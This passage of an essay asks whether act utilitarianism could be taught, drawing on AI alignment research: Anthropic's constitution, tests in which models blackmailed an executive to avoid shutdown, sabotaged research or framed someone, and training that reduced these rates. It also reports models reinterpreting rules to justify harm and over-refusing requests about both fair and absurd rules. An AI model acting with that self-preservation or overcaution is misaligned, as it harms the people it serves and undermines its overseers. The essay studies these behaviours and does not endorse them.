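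The constitution does not teach a moral theory. Anthropic says it cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its theorising, and wants Claude to take moral intuitions seriously even when nobody can justify them systematically. A commentary in Lawfare calls the document Aristotelian. Some of its rules would be strange in a utilitarian upbringing. Claude should not tell even white lies, and seven "hard constraints" forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. The constraints restrict only what Claude itself does, so it must never help anyone carry out a biological attack, but the constraints do not require it to prevent one. Anthropic admits that this has unattractive implications in rare cases, and accepts them because fixed limits make Claude more predictable.

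Hare would have liked that defence, since it justifies a firm rule by the results of having it. But a model that acquired the whole constitution would have a morality much closer to common morality than to Bentham's, which makes the constitution more like Esperanto than Epun.

### Whether the training carries over to new cases

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. In one test, the model handles a company's email, learns that an executive is about to shut the model down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

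| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | 3% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

To produce the answers with reasons, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, for instance to oppose deception and work openly within established rules, then deleted it before training the model on the answers. The conversations about other people's dilemmas worked best, although the AI only gave advice in them and had no stake in the outcome. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution. When the researchers skipped that revision, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

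These results are a harder test of extending a principle to new cases than most of the experiments on people. A model trained only to give good advice also behaved better when its own survival was at stake. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models did, as we would expect if it had memorised a list of verdicts.

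Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A model might learn to recite the constitution without being guided by it. The researchers found that models that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions about values better and blackmailed less, and concluded that the models were "somewhat internalizing" it. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because models trained on more of the documents could have improved on all these measures for that reason alone.

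Other findings suggest that internalisation was incomplete. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Similarly, a convert to utilitarianism might explain what utilitarians think about the footbridge case but give a different answer when a friend asks for her own opinion.

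### Cheese and the reasons for preferring it

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) shows more directly how a written explanation can determine what a model learns from examples. The researchers trained two copies of a small base model on documents that explained the same preferences about cheese. One copy's documents explained them by the value of affordability, and the other's by a liking for American culture. Both copies then learned from identical conversations in which an AI preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

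The copies generalised differently. The first copy's answers favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second copy's answers were more pro-American on politics. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

This is the problem of the calculator that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. The conversations fitted both values, so they could not determine which one the model would learn, but the documents could. Utilitarian parents who praise a girl for giving away her sweets face the same problem. If she learned as these models did, telling her the reason beforehand would greatly affect what she took from the praise. Aristotle, however, recommended practice first and reasons later.

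Li and colleagues then tried the method on tests like the one with Kyle. They wrote a document explaining, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and trained two larger models on material about it. After further training on examples of good behaviour, one model's rate of misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent and the other's from 54 to 7. A version of OpenAI's method reduced the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent. With enough examples, however, that version worked as well on the second model, so explanations may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

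The researchers also compared three versions of the document, all containing the same five rules. One had only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, broke them into many more detailed rules. Explanations and extra detail both improved behaviour in new situations, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harmful acts. In one model, such reinterpretation fell from 20 to 2 per cent with explanations, but only to 12 per cent with extra rules.

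Some experimental evidence therefore supports Anthropic's preference for giving reasons, though most of it comes from the company and its fellowship programme. The researchers did not try to teach act utilitarianism, so we can't tell whether explanations would work as well for a theory that conflicts with much of what a model has read.

### A utilitarian reward

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained models on a simple form of utilitarianism using rewards instead of a written statement, much as a parent might raise a child by praise and blame without telling her the theory. Gemma 2, a small model, repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. The table shows the combined points of the model and its opponent.

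| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Model defects | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

In a single round, a selfish player always does better by defecting. The researchers rewarded one version of the model with its own points and a utilitarian version with both players' combined points. A duty-based version lost three points whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. To keep the model from repeating text about the game from its training data, they called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game.

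Each version learned roughly what its reward encouraged. Against an opponent who copied its last move, the selfish version learned to defect and the utilitarian version learned to cooperate. The duty-based version almost never broke its rule. The researchers also trained some models with the selfish reward for the first half of training, then switched them to a moral reward. These models unlearned some of their selfishness, and in later tests they played much like models that had received only the moral reward.

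The researchers then tried the models on four other games with new names for the moves. The duty-based version still almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. But the utilitarian version cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where defecting would have produced a higher total. It seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

The table above shows why. Cooperating adds two points to the total whatever the opponent does, so "always cooperate" and "maximise the total" lead to the same move in every round of the training game. Practising that game could not have taught the model the difference. The researchers suggest this explanation, but also consider that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account. Either way, it had acquired something like the habits that practice might give a human convert.

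*MoralReason* (2025) objects that even the successes in new games prove little, because those games were so similar to the one used in training. It also criticises the method for rewarding moves but not the reasoning behind them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained one model on examples of "rational" choices and another on "moral" ones. Both offered equal splits when dividing money with a partner who could refuse, which illustrates how little a single game can reveal.

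Later work has found wider effects. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced its harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in settings unrelated to the games. This happened only with public goods games, which are group games like the one with the bowl of candies in Milan, and not with two-player games. The difficulty also had to suit the model's ability. Choosing to harm people less is still very different from act utilitarianism, which would sometimes require a harmful act.

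### Tests of moral competence

The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes two kinds of moral competence in a model. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons, and practical competence is the disposition to act on them. A philosophy professor who condemns eating meat but still eats it has more analytical than practical competence.

Models are now good at analysing written moral cases. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, reports that they identify the morally relevant features of short stories better than people do, including philosophers, and that irrelevant details hardly distract them. In earlier research by another team, philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma in a large set, and the best models' analyses met about 60 to 70 per cent of the criteria. When Lazar and a colleague asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers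 had, rather than analyses, the models scored up to 89 per cent.

Practical competence is less certain. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models on the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, set in situations with an explicit moral side. The models often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, though newer models may do better. Lazar's group found that OpenAI's models refused to help people get around rules at nearly the same high rate whether the rules were fair or absurd. Lazar attributes this to the models' training, not a lack of ability.

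Another of the group's experiments tested whether models' values are coherent. For example, seven statements might run from saving one person to saving a thousand. A model that thinks each is better than the one before should choose later statements over a fixed alternative more often than earlier ones. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent on this measure, compared with 10 per cent for a base model, and did better on subjects close to their moral training. Lazar suspects that on other subjects a model may revert to the mix of characters in the base model, but he has not yet tested this.

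None of these tests measures whether a model holds a particular theory. Lazar's group looks for reasonable, well-argued answers, which a follower of Ross could give as easily as a follower of Bentham.

The ETHICS benchmark, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, has a set of items labelled "utilitarianism", in which the model has to rate the more pleasant of two scenarios higher. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that this does not test adherence to utilitarianism. Every plausible moral theory can allow that pleasure matters, and utilitarianism differs from the others in its structure. Ross would agree with Bentham that finding a seat on the train is more pleasant than standing, but would disagree about whether to break a promise to get one for somebody else. Many utilitarians also think that well-being includes more than pleasure.

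Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as philosophers, relabelled 100 of the utilitarianism items. They disagreed with the official answer in 19 per cent of the pairs and thought 17 per cent of the items needed more context. Better labels would improve the benchmark as a test of what people enjoy, but it would need cases where moral theories disagree, such as Ross's promise and the footbridge, to detect an act utilitarian.

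Lazar proposes training one model to follow a theory only as a criterion of rightness and another to use it only as a decision procedure, then comparing their behavior. With act utilitarianism, researchers could find out whether a model that judged acts by their total results would go on keeping promises for their own sake, as Hare hoped, or whether the theory would gradually weaken the habit, as Williams predicted. The answer would apply only to that model, but it would show whether at least one learner could stably combine the theory with the habit.

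### The morality a model already has

A language model fails the test of having no earlier morality by a wider margin than any human convert. Before it is trained on its developer's principles, it has learned from sermons, court judgments, advice columns and probably Bentham's own writings. Anthropic relies on this earlier learning, because ethical words that its constitution leaves undefined generally have their ordinary meanings. Claude must already have learned those meanings, as a human convert has.

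Earlier learning can also interfere with learning the principles. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed people mainly because its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations. When it had to act on its own, it fell back on the text it had learned from before, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. Someone who converts in a hurry and then returns to the moral judgments of her childhood makes a similar kind of mistake.

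Models do not clearly pass the other tests of a native morality either. Nobody knows whether a model has feelings that could match its verdicts. Claude's writing helps to train later versions of Claude, but Claude writes much of this material with the text of the constitution available to it. The later models are therefore being taught a theory, rather than picking up a morality through an ordinary upbringing as children do.

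To learn anything about children from language models, researchers would need a very different experiment:

1. They would have to train a model from the beginning on text in which people praised, blamed and comforted one another as act utilitarians would. Removing common morality from the text would be difficult because, as Whewell noticed, ordinary words like "cruelty" already carry it.
2. The model should get about as much language as a child hears, and of a similar kind, with many remarks like "that hurt him" and no essays on ethics.
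3. Other copies should grow up on common morality, and on rules that no known society has, for comparison.
4. The copy that grew up on common morality should develop as children do. For example, it should approve of diverting a ball onto one child before it can explain why dropping him through a trapdoor seems worse.
5. Researchers should test every copy on broken promises and the footbridge before it has read any moral philosophy.

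If the utilitarian copy then judged by total well-being, this would weaken the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, because a learner with no innate moral faculty would have acquired the theory from the kind of evidence a child gets. It would not prove that a child could do the same. Large models can learn grammars based on counting words, which many linguists think no child could acquire natively, so they might also learn moralities that children cannot. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the model would have only words, whereas a child who hits her brother sees him cry and knows from experience what being hurt is like.
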